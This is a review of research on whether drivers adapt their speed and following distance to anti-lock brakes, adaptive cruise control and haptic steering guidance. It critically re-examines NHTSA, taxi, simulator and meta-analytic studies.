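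McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*, tested whether drivers with ABS steer themselves off the road in an emergency. They recruited 60 women and 60 men aged 25 to 55. The University of Iowa simulator had the cab of a real car, with ABS hardware from a Ford Taurus connected to the brake pedal. Eighty participants drove with ABS and 40 with conventional brakes. Half the ABS group first watched a video about how ABS works and how to use it, while everyone else saw only general safety information. The speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h) for half the participants and 55 mph (89 km/h) for the rest.

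The researchers took steps to make the emergency a surprise. They told participants to expect a drive of about half an hour, after which they would judge how realistic the simulator felt. After a practice stretch, participants followed a rural road, queued behind a slow truck on a hill, and then saw another car pass safely through the only intersection on the route. As they reached the intersection, a Buick pulled out from a stop sign on the right and stopped with its front bumper 1.8 m into their lane. It started to move when they were 2.5 or 3.0 s away, which at 72 km/h is 50 or 60 m.

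All the drivers braked and steered, and 79% braked first. On average, drivers had a foot over the brake pedal 1.14 s after the Buick moved, with no significant difference between the two brake systems. Nearly all (96%) braked hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels. None of the ABS drivers misused the system by lifting their foot when the pedal began to vibrate.

To get around the Buick, drivers with conventional brakes turned the steering wheel by 192 degrees on average and those with ABS by 125 degrees, which contradicted the theory that ABS drivers oversteer. A driver whose wheels have locked probably keeps turning because the car doesn't respond. Four of the 80 drivers with ABS (5%) and four of the 40 with conventional brakes (10%) left the road completely, but these numbers are too small to compare with confidence.

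The Buick was hit by fewer ABS drivers (31%) than conventional ones (43%).

The gap was not statistically significant at first, so chance alone could easily have produced it. McGehee and colleagues then replaced the speed limit in their analysis with each driver's actual speed when the Buick moved, and the effect of the brakes became significant (p = 0.03, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the brakes had no effect). The adjustment is sensible, but they seem to have made it after the first test found no significant effect.

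At the lower speed limit, 22% of drivers with ABS crashed, compared with 40% of those without it. McGehee and colleagues suggest that this difference would probably have been significant with groups of equal size. That looks optimistic, because the same percentages in two groups of 40 would give a p-value of about 0.09. Timing mattered far more than the brakes, as 60% of drivers crashed when the Buick moved while they were 2.5 s away, but 10% did when they were 3.0 s away.

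The instruction video did not help. Of the drivers who had seen it, 33% crashed, compared with 30% of the ABS drivers who had not. Those who crashed after instruction also hit the Buick at a higher average speed (52 versus 44 km/h), although the report calls this difference significant in one place and not significant in another.

A drive like this tests emergency handling well, because everyone meets the same hazard once and without warning, but it is a poor test of adaptation. The participants had driven for only about ten minutes before the emergency and had no chance to feel ABS work beforehand. Those who did not see the video may not have known what brakes they had. The researchers also told everyone how fast to drive, and participants largely obeyed, reaching the intersection at an average of 73 km/h under the lower limit and 86 km/h under the higher one. The report gives these speeds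 by speed limit but not by brake system, so they can't show whether drivers with ABS chose to go faster.

### The same emergency on a test track

NHTSA repeated the experiment with real cars on a track in Ohio, where 192 people drove on dry pavement and 53 on wet. A foam cutout with a life-size photograph of a car slid into their path at an intersection. About nine in ten participants said it had startled them, although nearly half of those on dry pavement thought the car was fake.

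| Share of drivers who hit the other car | Conventional brakes | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 45 mph limit | 40% | 22% |
| Simulator, 55 mph limit | 45% | 40% |
| Test track, dry | 45% | 38% |
| Test track, wet | 100% | 58% |

The difference was clearly significant only on wet pavement, where 97% of the ABS drivers braked hard enough to activate the system. On dry pavement only 32% did, so the system could not have helped most of them avoid a crash.

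The simulator and the track differed most in how often drivers activated ABS or locked the wheels on a dry road. Almost every driver in the Iowa simulator did so. Peak pedal force averaged about 400 newtons there, against 285 on the dry track, and drivers turned the steering wheel about twice as fast. Mazzae and colleagues attribute the faster steering to the simulator's limited motion and lack of road feel. Few drivers left the road on the track either, which supports the simulator's result on oversteering, but the simulator exaggerated how often ABS would activate on a dry road.

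Video instruction again did not reduce crashes. Practice in hard braking looked more useful. On dry pavement, 31% of the ABS drivers who had practiced crashed, compared with 44% of those who had not.

### A closed course where drivers went faster

Practice had a less welcome effect in Smiley and Rochford's 1991 experiment for Transport Canada. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) report in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* that 80 people drove on a closed course. Forty drove with ABS after hearing an explanation of its benefits, and 20 of them also practiced emergency stops for half an hour. The other 40 drove with standard brakes, half of them after braking practice.

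Drivers who had heard an explanation of ABS and practiced with it chose higher speeds on both wet and dry surfaces. Those who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster than people with standard brakes. Both ABS groups pressed the brake pedal harder. In a later paper on the experiment, Grant and Smiley reported that drivers who had seen how much control ABS gave them also accelerated faster and took a curved course at higher speed.

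The OECD's definition of adaptation excludes intended changes in behaviour. Higher speed clearly counts as adaptation, since ABS is not fitted to make people drive faster. Harder braking does not count, because manufacturers want drivers to press the pedal firmly and steadily when using the system.

Smiley and Rochford attributed the changes more to drivers' knowledge that they had ABS than to practice. That fits the pedal forces better than the speeds, which rose significantly only in the group that had practiced. But each group had only 20 drivers. If speeds on the course varied between people as much as they did in the Delft simulator, the averages of two such groups would typically differ by about 4 km/h by chance. Being told about ABS, without practice, may therefore have had a modest effect on speed that the experiment could not detect.

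The setting also made adaptation likely. The drivers had just been taught the advantages of ABS, and they were on a course with no traffic, police or destination to reach. Some may have felt encouraged to try out the brakes. The experiment is good evidence that people can use up the safety margin ABS provides, but it provides little evidence of how many do so in everyday driving.

### Two studies on Ohio roads

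NHTSA looked for the same effect in ordinary traffic. For the first study, researchers stood on overpasses above four divided highways with a laser speed gun and a video camera, and measured the speed of cars as they drove away. Drivers couldn't know anyone was measuring them until it was too late to slow down. The researchers used the license plates to find out which cars had ABS.

The final sample contained 7,464 vehicles. Those with ABS averaged 69.9 mph (112.5 km/h) and the rest 69.5 mph (111.9 km/h). After accounting for the site, the age of the car and whether the road was wet, Mazzae and colleagues found no significant effect of ABS on speed (p = 0.86).

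That conclusion is a little too simple. ABS cars were faster at all four sites, and a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.001, so chance probably doesn't explain the raw gap. One of the study's tables also lists p-values between 0.001 and 0.011 for brake system among cars traveling at or above 66, 67, 68 and 69 mph, although according to the text no such subset showed an effect. But the gap may have nothing to do with brakes. The newest cars were the fastest and were probably more likely to have ABS, and people who pay for extra safety equipment may differ from other drivers in many ways.

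In any case, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so an extra 0.4 mph lengthens it by about 1%, which is far too little to explain a 28% rise in fatal run-off-road crashes. However, the average could hide a larger increase among a minority of drivers. It would also be 0.4 mph higher if one ABS driver in five drove 2 mph faster and the others did not change their speed.

The study covered only daytime traffic on main highways, and three of the four sites were straight. Good brakes give drivers little reason to go faster on such roads. The study would not have detected drivers taking bends faster or following more closely because of ABS.

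### What twelve drivers could have revealed

In the second study, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (2002), Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues lent 12 commuters cars with hidden sensors. Each commuter drove for one month with ABS and one month without it, and half had ABS first. For the month without ABS, the researchers pulled the system's fuse and covered every sign of it on the car.

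The drivers knew which brakes they had, but not that the study was about brakes. An experimenter handed over each car as a salesperson would, listing its features, including the brake system. After a month, the drivers were told that a sensor had failed and received a seemingly identical car with the other kind of brakes.

The drivers' speed hardly changed with ABS. Over whole trips, counting only time spent at 55 mph or more, they averaged 65.1 mph (104.8 km/h) with ABS and 65.3 mph (105.1 km/h) without it. Their acceleration, steering, lane changes and overtaking did not differ significantly either.

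With so few people, the obvious worry is that the study would have missed a real effect. Most drivers' average speeds in the two months differed by no more than 2 mph, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2 mph for these differences. The uncertainty in the average change is then

2 / √12 ≈ 0.6 mph

On that assumption, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 1.8 mph (3 km/h). It could easily have missed a change of 1 km/h, but it would almost certainly have detected an increase of 5 km/h, a size that matters in many simulator experiments.

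Mazzae and colleagues argue that the study was sensitive enough because it detected differences between age groups. The argument has some force, because brakes were compared within subjects, while ages were compared between two groups of six. But the age differences were large, so detecting them doesn't show that the study could detect a small effect. Younger drivers averaged 3 mph faster over whole trips and drove 14% of their miles at 10 mph or more above the limit, compared with 0.2% for the older group.

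The evidence on following distance is much weaker. Headway sensors failed in three of the six cars, leaving usable averages for only six drivers, half of the total. These drivers kept a slightly longer headway with ABS (1.52 s) than without it (1.39 s). This is the opposite of what would be expected if drivers adapted to ABS, but six drivers are too few to draw a conclusion.

Two features of the study may also have hidden adaptation. Eight of the 12 drivers said that their own car had ABS, so they may have brought established habits to both months. The sensors also recorded only 17 ABS activations in the whole study, mostly when someone braked over a bump or a rough patch of road, and only one in anything like an emergency. If people adapt by learning from better outcomes, as Kovordányi proposes, these drivers had almost no opportunity to do so.

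### Taxi drivers in Munich and Norway

The best-known evidence that drivers adapt to ABS comes from taxis in ordinary traffic. In a study published in 1987, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with ABS or conventional brakes. The drivers knew which brakes they had, but not that some of their passengers were observers rating their driving. The observers did not know which taxis had ABS. According to a summary by McGehee and colleagues, the drivers with ABS drove significantly less cautiously.

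Random assignment rules out the possibility that faster drivers prefer cars with ABS, which the highway study could not exclude. The observers also could not have favored one group. The measure is a weakness, because a passenger's judgment of caution is harder to interpret than a speed or a distance.

In a 1997 paper, Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo found that Norwegian taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead more closely than those without it. They observed taxis already in service, so differences between the drivers or the cars may have contributed. The result still suggests that a study measuring only speed could miss changes in how drivers behave with ABS.

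### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that many drivers don't know enough about ABS to adapt to it. In a 1998 NHTSA national telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS, and many who had heard of it could not say what it did. Among drivers of cars with ABS, 65% had received no instruction on its benefits before using it. The taxi drivers in Munich and everyone with ABS on the Canadian course knew they had it. Drivers' ignorance could therefore have diluted any effect among the 7,464 cars on the highway.

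It can't explain the results for the 12 commuters, though, because the experimenters had told them about their brakes. The Canadian drivers who received an explanation but no practice did not speed up significantly either. Both findings favor Evans's view, that merely hearing about a safety feature has little influence, over the OECD experts' view that it can be enough. In the telephone survey, a small share of people said they were willing to change their driving habits if they had ABS, and some owners thought it allowed them to follow other vehicles more closely. These answers suggest that some people respond to what they believe about ABS, but they are weak evidence of what people do on the road.

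The amount of practice drivers had with ABS fits the pattern better. The people who clearly drove faster had spent half an hour feeling ABS work in hard stops, whereas the commuters had felt it once or twice in a month. Taxi drivers spend long days in city traffic and probably activate ABS more often than commuters, although nobody measured this in Munich. If practice is what matters, training can also lead people to drive faster. The exercises that seemed to help people avoid the foam car in Ohio resemble those that preceded faster driving in Canada.

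One result from the Ohio track is hard to reconcile with this account. Some ABS drivers there also received both instruction and practice, yet ABS drivers did not press the brake pedal harder than the others when the foam car appeared. Smiley and Rochford had found greater pedal force with ABS. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Canadian drivers expected to stop, while those in Ohio were reacting to a surprise. Drivers who have learned a new way to brake may still fall back on old habits when they have no time to think.

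Taxi drivers also have more to gain than private drivers from adapting to ABS by driving faster, because saving a few minutes on each trip can mean more fares. Peltzman's model, in which drivers trade safety against speed, predicts a larger response from people who value their time more. The Munich study can't separate this motive from the taxi drivers' greater experience, so its result may not apply to everyone who owns a car with ABS.

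The findings conflict more because the researchers measured different things than because the studies had low statistical power. Smiley and Rochford's drivers also waited longer before they began to brake, and the Norwegian taxis differed in following distance. A speed gun cannot record either of these differences. The highway study was large enough to detect a speed difference of about a third of a mile per hour, and even the study of 12 commuters would probably have detected an increase of 3 km/h. Low power is a serious problem only for headway.

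The studies suggest that drivers can adapt to ABS when they know about it, have felt what it does and have something to gain. Most private drivers probably adapt very little, at least in how fast they drive on highways. NHTSA's researchers concluded that adaptation does not explain the rise in run-off-road crashes. They are probably right about the average driver, but they acknowledged that the highway study could not address risk-takers or drunk drivers, who may account for a large share of fatal run-off-road crashes.

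None of these experiments separated knowing about ABS from having it. To do that, researchers would have to tell some drivers with conventional brakes that they have ABS, and tell some drivers with ABS that they don't. This would be dangerous on a road but easy in a simulator, where software can change the brakes without anyone noticing. Participants would need to return for several sessions, choose their own speed on wet and winding roads, and practice hard braking at different stages. If those who wrongly believed they had ABS drove faster, this would show that belief alone can cause adaptation.

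## Speed and following distance with adaptive cruise control

If drivers adapt more to assistance they notice, adaptive cruise control (ACC) should change everyday driving more than anti-lock brakes do. Speed and following distance are the obvious things to measure.

Speed is a better measure than following distance of how drivers adapt to adaptive cruise control (ACC), because on an open road drivers choose the speed that ACC holds. In most of the early experiments, researchers preset the following distance, so a shorter gap with ACC is weak evidence of how drivers adapt.

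### Faster driving on a simulated motorway

Hoedemaeker's *Driving with intelligent vehicles* describes two fixed-base simulator experiments from the late 1990s at the University of Groningen. In the first, a joint project with Brookhuis, 38 people drove the same motorway route with and without ACC. They had been sorted into four groups by a questionnaire, based on whether they said they drove fast and whether they could ignore distractions. Hoedemaeker expected both traits to matter because ACC reduces a driver's control over speed and may make it easier to become distracted.

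With ACC, people drove faster, spent more time in the left lane and swayed more within their lane. Their shortest time headway decreased, and they merged in less time and at higher speed. Nobody crashed. People who described themselves as fast drivers drove faster, but the ability to ignore distractions made no measurable difference.

The drive also included an emergency stop, in which drivers braked harder with ACC. The self-described slow drivers changed the most. According to Hoetink (2003), in *Advanced Cruise Control en verkeersveiligheid*, a Dutch review of the early research, the fast drivers braked hard with or without the system, while the slow drivers normally braked gently but had to brake as hard as the fast ones when using ACC. In busy traffic, the slow drivers also drove faster with ACC, at 75 km/h instead of 70, which was about the speed of the fast group.

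The system's headway settings could have caused much of this levelling. According to Hoetink, the fast drivers kept an average headway of 2.5 s without ACC and the slow drivers 3.5 s. With ACC the average was just under 1.5 s, because the researchers had set the system to 1.0 or 1.5 s for much of the experiment. At 75 km/h, 3.5 s is 73 m and 1.5 s is 31 m. A driver who is 42 m closer must brake harder for the same hazard, however alert they are. The slow drivers' headway shrank the most, so they would have changed the most even if ACC had affected everyone's attention equally.

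The instructions given to participants also affect when they brake. Hoedemaeker asked participants to drive as they normally would but to intervene only when they really had to. Participants who follow this instruction will brake later than car owners, who can brake whenever they feel uneasy.

The higher speed is therefore the best evidence of adaptation, but it may depend on an unusual system. The simulated ACC could stop the car completely from any speed, which Hoetink calls unrealistic for the time. Hoetink suspects that participants took more risks because they knew the car would always stop.

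### Overtaking and intersections on rural roads

In the second experiment, Hoedemaeker had 30 people drive on both a motorway and a rural road. This ACC held a gap of 0.6 or 1.8 s, or let the driver switch between the two. On the rural road, it did not affect average speed, but two situations became more dangerous.

Drivers with ACC pulled out into smaller gaps in the oncoming traffic when overtaking. Hoedemaeker considered whether this made overtaking more efficient, but some participants forgot to override the system while they were in the opposite lane, which counts against that interpretation. ACC then detected the oncoming traffic and began to brake, just as the driver was trying to get past as quickly as possible. These drivers had made a mistake about the system, but such a mistake does less to explain why drivers chose smaller gaps.

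Drivers also had to give way to traffic from the right at intersections, where the forward-looking sensor could not help them. Hoedemaeker had told all of them about this limit but reports that they still reacted later with ACC, perhaps because the system had left them less active.

This result calls for caution. Hoedemaeker appears to have compared when drivers with ACC pressed the brake with when drivers without it lifted their foot off the accelerator. Drivers normally lift their foot before braking, so some delay would appear even if both groups noticed the other car at the same time. Heart rates in these situations were also higher with ACC, which doesn't fit well with the idea of an underactive driver, although alarm at noticing the other car late could have raised them.

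Hoedemaeker concluded that ACC makes driving easier when it is already easy, but harder when it is difficult. Manufacturers had designed the system for following other cars on a motorway, but drivers liked it just as much on rural roads, so they would probably use it there too.

### Nine comparisons and an average close to zero

Other laboratories reported different effects on speed. Dragutinovic, Brookhuis and colleagues (2005), in *Behavioural effects of Advanced Cruise Control Use*, tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools the results of several studies. They found nine usable comparisons from driving simulators. Besides Hoedemaeker's two, these came from the following experiments:

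- In 1994 Hogema, van der Horst and Janssen tested several versions of "intelligent cruise control", an early name for ACC, at the Dutch research organisation TNO. Roadside transmitters sent the car information about local speed limits.
- In 1996 Hogema and Janssen had 12 men drive at TNO with an ACC that held 1.5 s and braked only moderately.
- In the same year Nilsson and Nåbo, at Sweden's road research institute, compared driving without help to two systems. One was automatic and the other only gave the driver information.
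- In 1997 Stanton, Young and McCaulder had 12 students follow a car in a simulator at Southampton.
- In 2002 Brook-Carter and colleagues tested an urban ACC that could stop and start again. Half of their 32 participants were under 25 and half over 60.
- Also in 2002, Törnros and colleagues had 24 people drive 120 km in a Swedish moving-base simulator.

For each comparison, Dragutinovic and colleagues subtracted the mean speed without ACC from the mean speed with it. The table lists their results from the largest decrease to the largest increase. A dash means they had no usable figure for mean time headway.

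| Experiment | System | People | Change in speed (km/h) | Change in headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNO, 1994 | ACC with speed-limit information | 12 | −3.85 | – |
| TNO, 1996 | ACC | 12 | −3.68 | +0.20 |
| Sweden, 1996 | Information only | 20 | −1.50 | +0.29 |
| Groningen, second experiment | ACC | 30 | −0.11 | – |
| Southampton, 1997 | ACC | 12 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Sweden, 2002 | ACC | 24 | +0.10 | – |
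| Sweden, 1996 | Automatic ACC | 20 | +0.90 | −0.11 |
| Urban driving, 2002 | ACC with stop and go | 32 | +1.00 | – |
| Groningen, first experiment | ACC able to stop completely | 38 | +8.00 | −1.1 to −3.0 |

The plain average of the nine speed changes is 0.0956 km/h. It is this small because one large increase cancels several decreases, and treating the data slightly differently changes it. Dragutinovic and colleagues were therefore right not to conclude from it that ACC doesn't affect speed. The first figure below is theirs, and the others are new calculations from their table.

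| Method | Average change in speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| All nine, equal weight | +0.1 |
| Without the first Groningen experiment | −0.9 |
| All nine, weighted by number of people | +1.2 |
| Weighted, without the first Groningen experiment | −0.4 |
| Median of the nine | 0.0 |

Whether ACC appears to increase or reduce driving speed therefore depends on a single experiment. If the nine results were a random sample of possible experiments, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about −2.6 to +2.8 km/h. Changes of that size would matter for safety. Dragutinovic and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional 1 km/h leads to 3% more accidents, though they warn against applying it too directly.

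They gave every experiment equal weight, partly because the publications lacked the statistics needed for better weighting. They added that weighting by sample size would only give the Groningen result more influence and would not change the sign of any individual effect. Both points are correct, but neither makes the average more reliable. It is also unclear how many participants to count. Their overview lists 60 for the 1994 experiment, while their table of effects uses 12, probably because each person drove only one version of the system. Counting all 60 would lower the weighted average from 1.2 to 0.2 km/h.

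Some of the individual figures are less informative than they seem. Hoetink points out that the Southampton students were told to follow the car in front without overtaking, so that car determined their speed and a difference of zero was almost guaranteed. Dragutinovic and colleagues entered zero whenever a publication stated only that a difference was not significant, which they acknowledge probably understates the true effects.

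Nilsson and Nåbo's two comparisons each involve 20 people, but only 30 took part in total, so the same ten unassisted drivers presumably served in both. If those ten happened to drive slowly, the estimated effect of both systems on speed would be too high. If drivers varied as much as in the Delft simulator, the average speeds of two groups of ten would typically differ by nearly 6 km/h by chance, much more than the recorded differences of −1.5 and +0.9 km/h.

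Opposite changes within one experiment can also cancel out in an average. Hoetink reports that drivers in Hoedemaeker's second experiment went slower with ACC on a quiet motorway and faster on a busy one, but the meta-analysis gives only the average change, −0.11 km/h. Törnros and colleagues found almost no change in mean speed, but drivers' maximum speed fell, by around 10 km/h in busy traffic according to Hoetink. This may have happened because ACC holds speed steadier than a driver using the accelerator, who drifts above and below the speed they want, rather than because drivers became more cautious.

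### Do more capable systems make people drive faster?

Dragutinovic and colleagues thought the results went in different directions because some systems did more for the driver than others. The three largest increases came from systems that, in their view, did more than ordinary ACC: Hoedemaeker's first system, the urban ACC, and Nilsson and Nåbo's automatic version. They concluded that people drive faster and follow more closely when a system takes over more of the task.

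The idea is plausible because a car that can stop by itself provides a larger safety margin than one that can only slow down, so the driver has more of it to use up. The pattern in the table also looks striking at first. If the type of system made no difference, three systems picked in advance would take the top three places out of nine only one time in 84.

Dragutinovic and colleagues looked for what the positive effects had in common only after seeing that some effects were positive and others negative. The nine experiments differed in country, simulator, traffic, instructions and participants, so the researchers had a good chance of finding a common feature.

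Their classification is also open to dispute. It is unclear why Nilsson and Nåbo's automatic system belongs with cars that can stop by themselves. It did more than the information-only version, but so does any ordinary ACC. Hoedemaeker's second system counts as ordinary, although Hoetink's review shows that it worked at all speeds from 0 to 150 km/h and braked at 0.3 to 0.6 g (g being the acceleration due to gravity). The ACC that Törnros and colleagues used reached only 0.25 g and did not work below 50 km/h. If these two systems swapped categories, the more capable group would have effects of +8.0, +1.0 and −0.1 km/h, and the results would no longer divide neatly by category.

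The size of the effect again depends on Hoedemaeker's first experiment, in Groningen. Dragutinovic and colleagues give an average increase of 2.5 km/h for the four experiments in which speed rose, including the one with ordinary ACC, where it rose by 0.1 km/h. Without Hoedemaeker's experiment, the average is 0.7 km/h.

*A simulator evaluation of different forms of intelligent cruise control*, the 1994 TNO report by Hogema, van der Horst and Janssen, tests the effect of the system's level of control more directly, by varying it within a single experiment. Some versions of the system told drivers about a special speed limit and left the decision to them, while others made the car obey it. Only the versions that intervened reduced speed on the sections with a special limit, because the car enforced the limit. However, drivers whose cars had slowed them down went faster on other parts of the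 road.

That compensation is clearly adaptation, and it suggests a better version of the hypothesis. How much a system controls may matter less than whether it takes away something drivers want, such as time, and leaves them free to recover it elsewhere. Peltzman's trade-off between safety and speed suggests something similar.

The comparison that best supports Dragutinovic and colleagues is between Hoedemaeker's two experiments. Both used the same simulator, similar instructions and similar kinds of people, and speed rose clearly only with the system that could always stop the car. But the roads and the available gaps also differed. To isolate the effect of braking power, an experiment would have to vary only how hard the system can brake, and let each driver experience its limits before measuring their speed. Dragutinovic and colleagues called their results suggestive and asked for further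 experiments.

### Gaps set by the experimenter

The conclusion about following distance has weaker support than the one about speed. Dragutinovic and colleagues state that the experiments with higher speeds also had shorter headways. But Brook-Carter and colleagues measured distance instead of time, so only two experiments showed a decrease in mean time headway: Hoedemaeker's first and Nilsson and Nåbo's test of the automatic system. Dragutinovic and colleagues also acknowledge that the experimenters had fixed most of the ACC headways beforehand.

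When ACC keeps a fixed time gap, its measured effect on following distance depends on how closely people follow without it. Hoedemaeker's participants kept 2.5 to 3.5 s by hand, so a setting of 1.5 s was bound to bring them closer to the car in front. Hoetink doubts that such long headways are common in busy Dutch traffic, where the average measured on motorways is around 1.2 s. If the participants had kept that average headway, the same ACC would have lengthened it by 0.3 s, and the experiment would have counted as evidence that ACC increases following distance.

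In Nilsson and Nåbo's study, drivers using the information-only system controlled the following distance themselves and increased it by 0.29 s, which was a change in their behavior. With the automatic system, the gap shrank by 0.11 s, but the car was keeping the distance, so the decrease may reflect only the system's setting.

In *Effects of intelligent cruise control on driving behaviour*, Hogema and Janssen report that ACC made both headway and speed more consistent when following another car. Hoetink adds that the share of headways below one second fell from 29% to 2%. This is a considerable gain in safety if it carries over to the road, but it is the intended effect of a 1.5 s setting, not driver adaptation. Drivers themselves adapted by choosing a lower speed on a clear road with ACC than without it, and they reacted later when they had to take over, especially in the first runs.

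Participants also may not have liked the gaps they received. In *Effects of ACC on driver behaviour, workload and acceptance*, Törnros, Nilsson and colleagues gave each driver a minimum headway of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.5 s. When they asked about preferred settings in a separate test, the average answers were between 1.5 and 2.5 s for the motorway and between 1.7 and 3.2 s for the rural road, so most participants had been driving with a shorter gap than they wanted. Minimum time to collision fell in three ordinary traffic situations, but because the researchers chose the headways, this is not evidence that drivers became less careful.

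### Letting drivers choose

An experiment can separate the two influences by measuring three gaps for each person: the one they keep by hand, the one they choose with ACC, and the one the system actually holds. The observed change then has two parts:

change in gap = (gap held − gap chosen with ACC) + (gap chosen with ACC − gap kept by hand)

A change in following distance with adaptive cruise control (ACC) can combine the driver's adaptation with the effect of the experimenter's setting. Suppose a driver keeps a 1.8 s gap by hand and would choose 1.6 s with ACC, but the experimenter sets the system to 1.0 s. The gap shrinks by 0.8 s, of which 0.2 s comes from the driver's adaptation and 0.6 s from the experimenter's setting.

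Drivers' preferred headway is hard to measure because people tend to stay near the headway they start with. In the TNO experiment reported in *Behavioural aspects of automatic vehicle guidance*, participants sat in an automated car and adjusted its headway until it felt comfortable. They settled on an average of 0.70 s when the initial headway was very short and 1.46 s when it was long. This 0.76 s difference is larger than any change in headway in the meta-analysis outside Groningen. A manufacturer's default setting could similarly influence owners who never explore the menu.

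Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, measured each participant's limit by both widening and narrowing the gap to the car ahead. In one sequence the gap began at 0.5 s and grew by 0.5 s every 20 seconds. In another it began at 4.0 s and shrank. Participants steered but had no control over speed, and said "now" when the distance stopped or started feeling risky. A second group did the same for comfort. If someone spoke at 1.5 s in the growing sequence, the simulator went back to 1.0 s and repeated that part in steps of 0.1 s, or 2.8 m at 100 km/h.

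Participants also used the pedals to set the distance themselves, again starting from both 0.5 and 4.0 s. Siebert and colleagues found no significant difference between the same person's preferred headway with and without assistance, or across speeds of 50, 100 and 150 km/h. Preferred headway varied much more between people than between assisted and unassisted driving.

This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that ACC by itself makes drivers want to follow more closely. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small one, and the participants were concentrating on the gap because the researchers had asked them to. An owner who has used ACC for months without incident might also accept a distance that felt risky on the first day.

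Data from real cars show the same tendency. Hoetink describes an American trial in which Fancher, Ervin and Bogard lent cars with ACC to 108 people for two to five weeks. The drivers could choose a headway of 1.1, 1.5 or 2.1 s, and they kept slightly longer headways with ACC than when driving manually. The system could slow the car only gently, at up to 0.07 g, which may have encouraged them to leave more room. In Hoedemaeker's second experiment, drivers could switch between 0.6 and 1.8 s. Fast drivers used the short setting more often and slow drivers the long one, so a single average would describe neither group well.

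A good experiment on ACC would therefore offer closely spaced distance settings, start half of the participants at the shortest and half at the longest, and record every time a driver accelerates to close the gap or brakes to open it. These interventions reveal discomfort with a setting even when the driver doesn't change it. To test whether ACC raises speed independently of its effect on distance, the experimenter could also set the system to each person's own manual headway. If people still drove faster, a shorter gap could not be the reason.

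Drivers may prefer an automated car to be more cautious than they are. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive along a highway in a moving-base simulator at the German Aerospace Center. The participants then let the car drive itself and used a touchscreen menu to adjust its driving style, including how it followed and overtook other vehicles. After these adjustments, the car drove more slowly than the participants had, kept longer headways and accelerated more smoothly, for both cautious and aggressive drivers.

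Unlike ACC, this system also steered and changed lanes, so participants judged the ride more as passengers would. They had all driven manually first, so some of the difference may come from getting used to the simulator. The researchers also decided how far each setting on the menu could go. If even the sportiest setting stays within safety limits, the car will look more careful than an aggressive driver, whichever setting that driver chooses.

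## Speed with steering and lane-keeping assistance

With steering assistance, drivers still control the pedals, so any change in speed is their choice. But most experiments on haptic steering guidance kept the car at a constant speed, so drivers could not adapt in the most obvious way, by changing speed. Melman and colleagues designed their 2017 experiment at Delft to find out what drivers do when they can choose their speed.

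The 24 participants, 17 men and 7 women with an average age of 28, drove along a 2.2 m wide lane lined with cones. There was no other traffic, and they could take every bend in the first 12 km at full throttle. The difficulty of staying between the cones was the main limit on their speed, so if steering assistance makes people drive faster anywhere, it should do so here.

### Three versions of the guidance

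Each participant drove once without help and once with each of three systems. One system, continuous guidance, always pushed the steering wheel toward the middle of the lane, with a torque proportional to a weighted sum of the predicted distance from the lane center and the predicted error in heading.

Fading guidance worked the same way up to 125 km/h. Between 125 and 130 km/h, the computer multiplied the torque by (130 − v) / 5, where v is the speed in km/h, so at 127.5 km/h the driver felt half the usual torque. It gave no torque above 130 km/h.

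Lane-edge guidance turned on only when the car was about to be 20 cm from the center, where it would touch a cone. It then applied a torque of P × e × K until the predicted error fell below 10 cm. Melman and colleagues note that the lane-keeping assistance on sale at the time worked similarly.

Anyone rebuilding these systems from the paper's constants (P = 0.08, D = 0.9 and K = 2.0) would probably need to swap P and D. Lane-edge guidance was off 84% of the time and its torque averaged 0.06 newton meters (Nm) overall, so it averaged roughly 0.38 Nm when it was on. A predicted error of 20 cm gives 0.36 Nm with P = 0.9, but only 0.03 Nm with P = 0.08.

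### Faster driving and better lane keeping

| Average per drive | No guidance | Continuous | Fading | Lane-edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Distance from lane center (cm) | 8.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Time to get back between the cones (s) | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
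| Median time to line crossing (s) | 1.32 | 1.89 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

People drove 7.6 km/h faster with continuous guidance than without it. The increase was statistically significant (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons) and occurred on both straights and bends. It saved them about half a minute on a drive of just over seven minutes.

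The drivers also spent less than half as much time outside the cones and found the drive much less demanding. If they chose their speed to keep the amount of steering constant, as Melman's later experiment tentatively suggested, they should have sped up until they were again making 0.73 steering reversals per second. They made only 0.51, although the car could go much faster.

### Were the drivers safer?

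Drivers with continuous guidance were less likely to drift out of the lane, but they were less able to stop when necessary.

Comparing fading with continuous guidance gives a rough estimate of how much of the extra safety margin drivers used up by driving faster. Fading guidance gave the same help as continuous guidance 95% of the time, but drivers kept nearly to their normal speed, and their median time to line crossing was 0.77 s longer than without guidance. With continuous guidance it was 0.57 s longer. Drivers with continuous guidance therefore lost about a quarter of the possible gain by driving faster, which makes f about −0.26 in Evans's formula. The 0.20 s difference between the two systems was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.071), so the true share could be close to zero or much larger than a quarter.

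*Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018) cites a federal estimate that 54% of US traffic deaths in 2014 involved a vehicle crossing an edge line or centerline. A system that halves such departures could easily prevent more deaths than some extra speed would cause.

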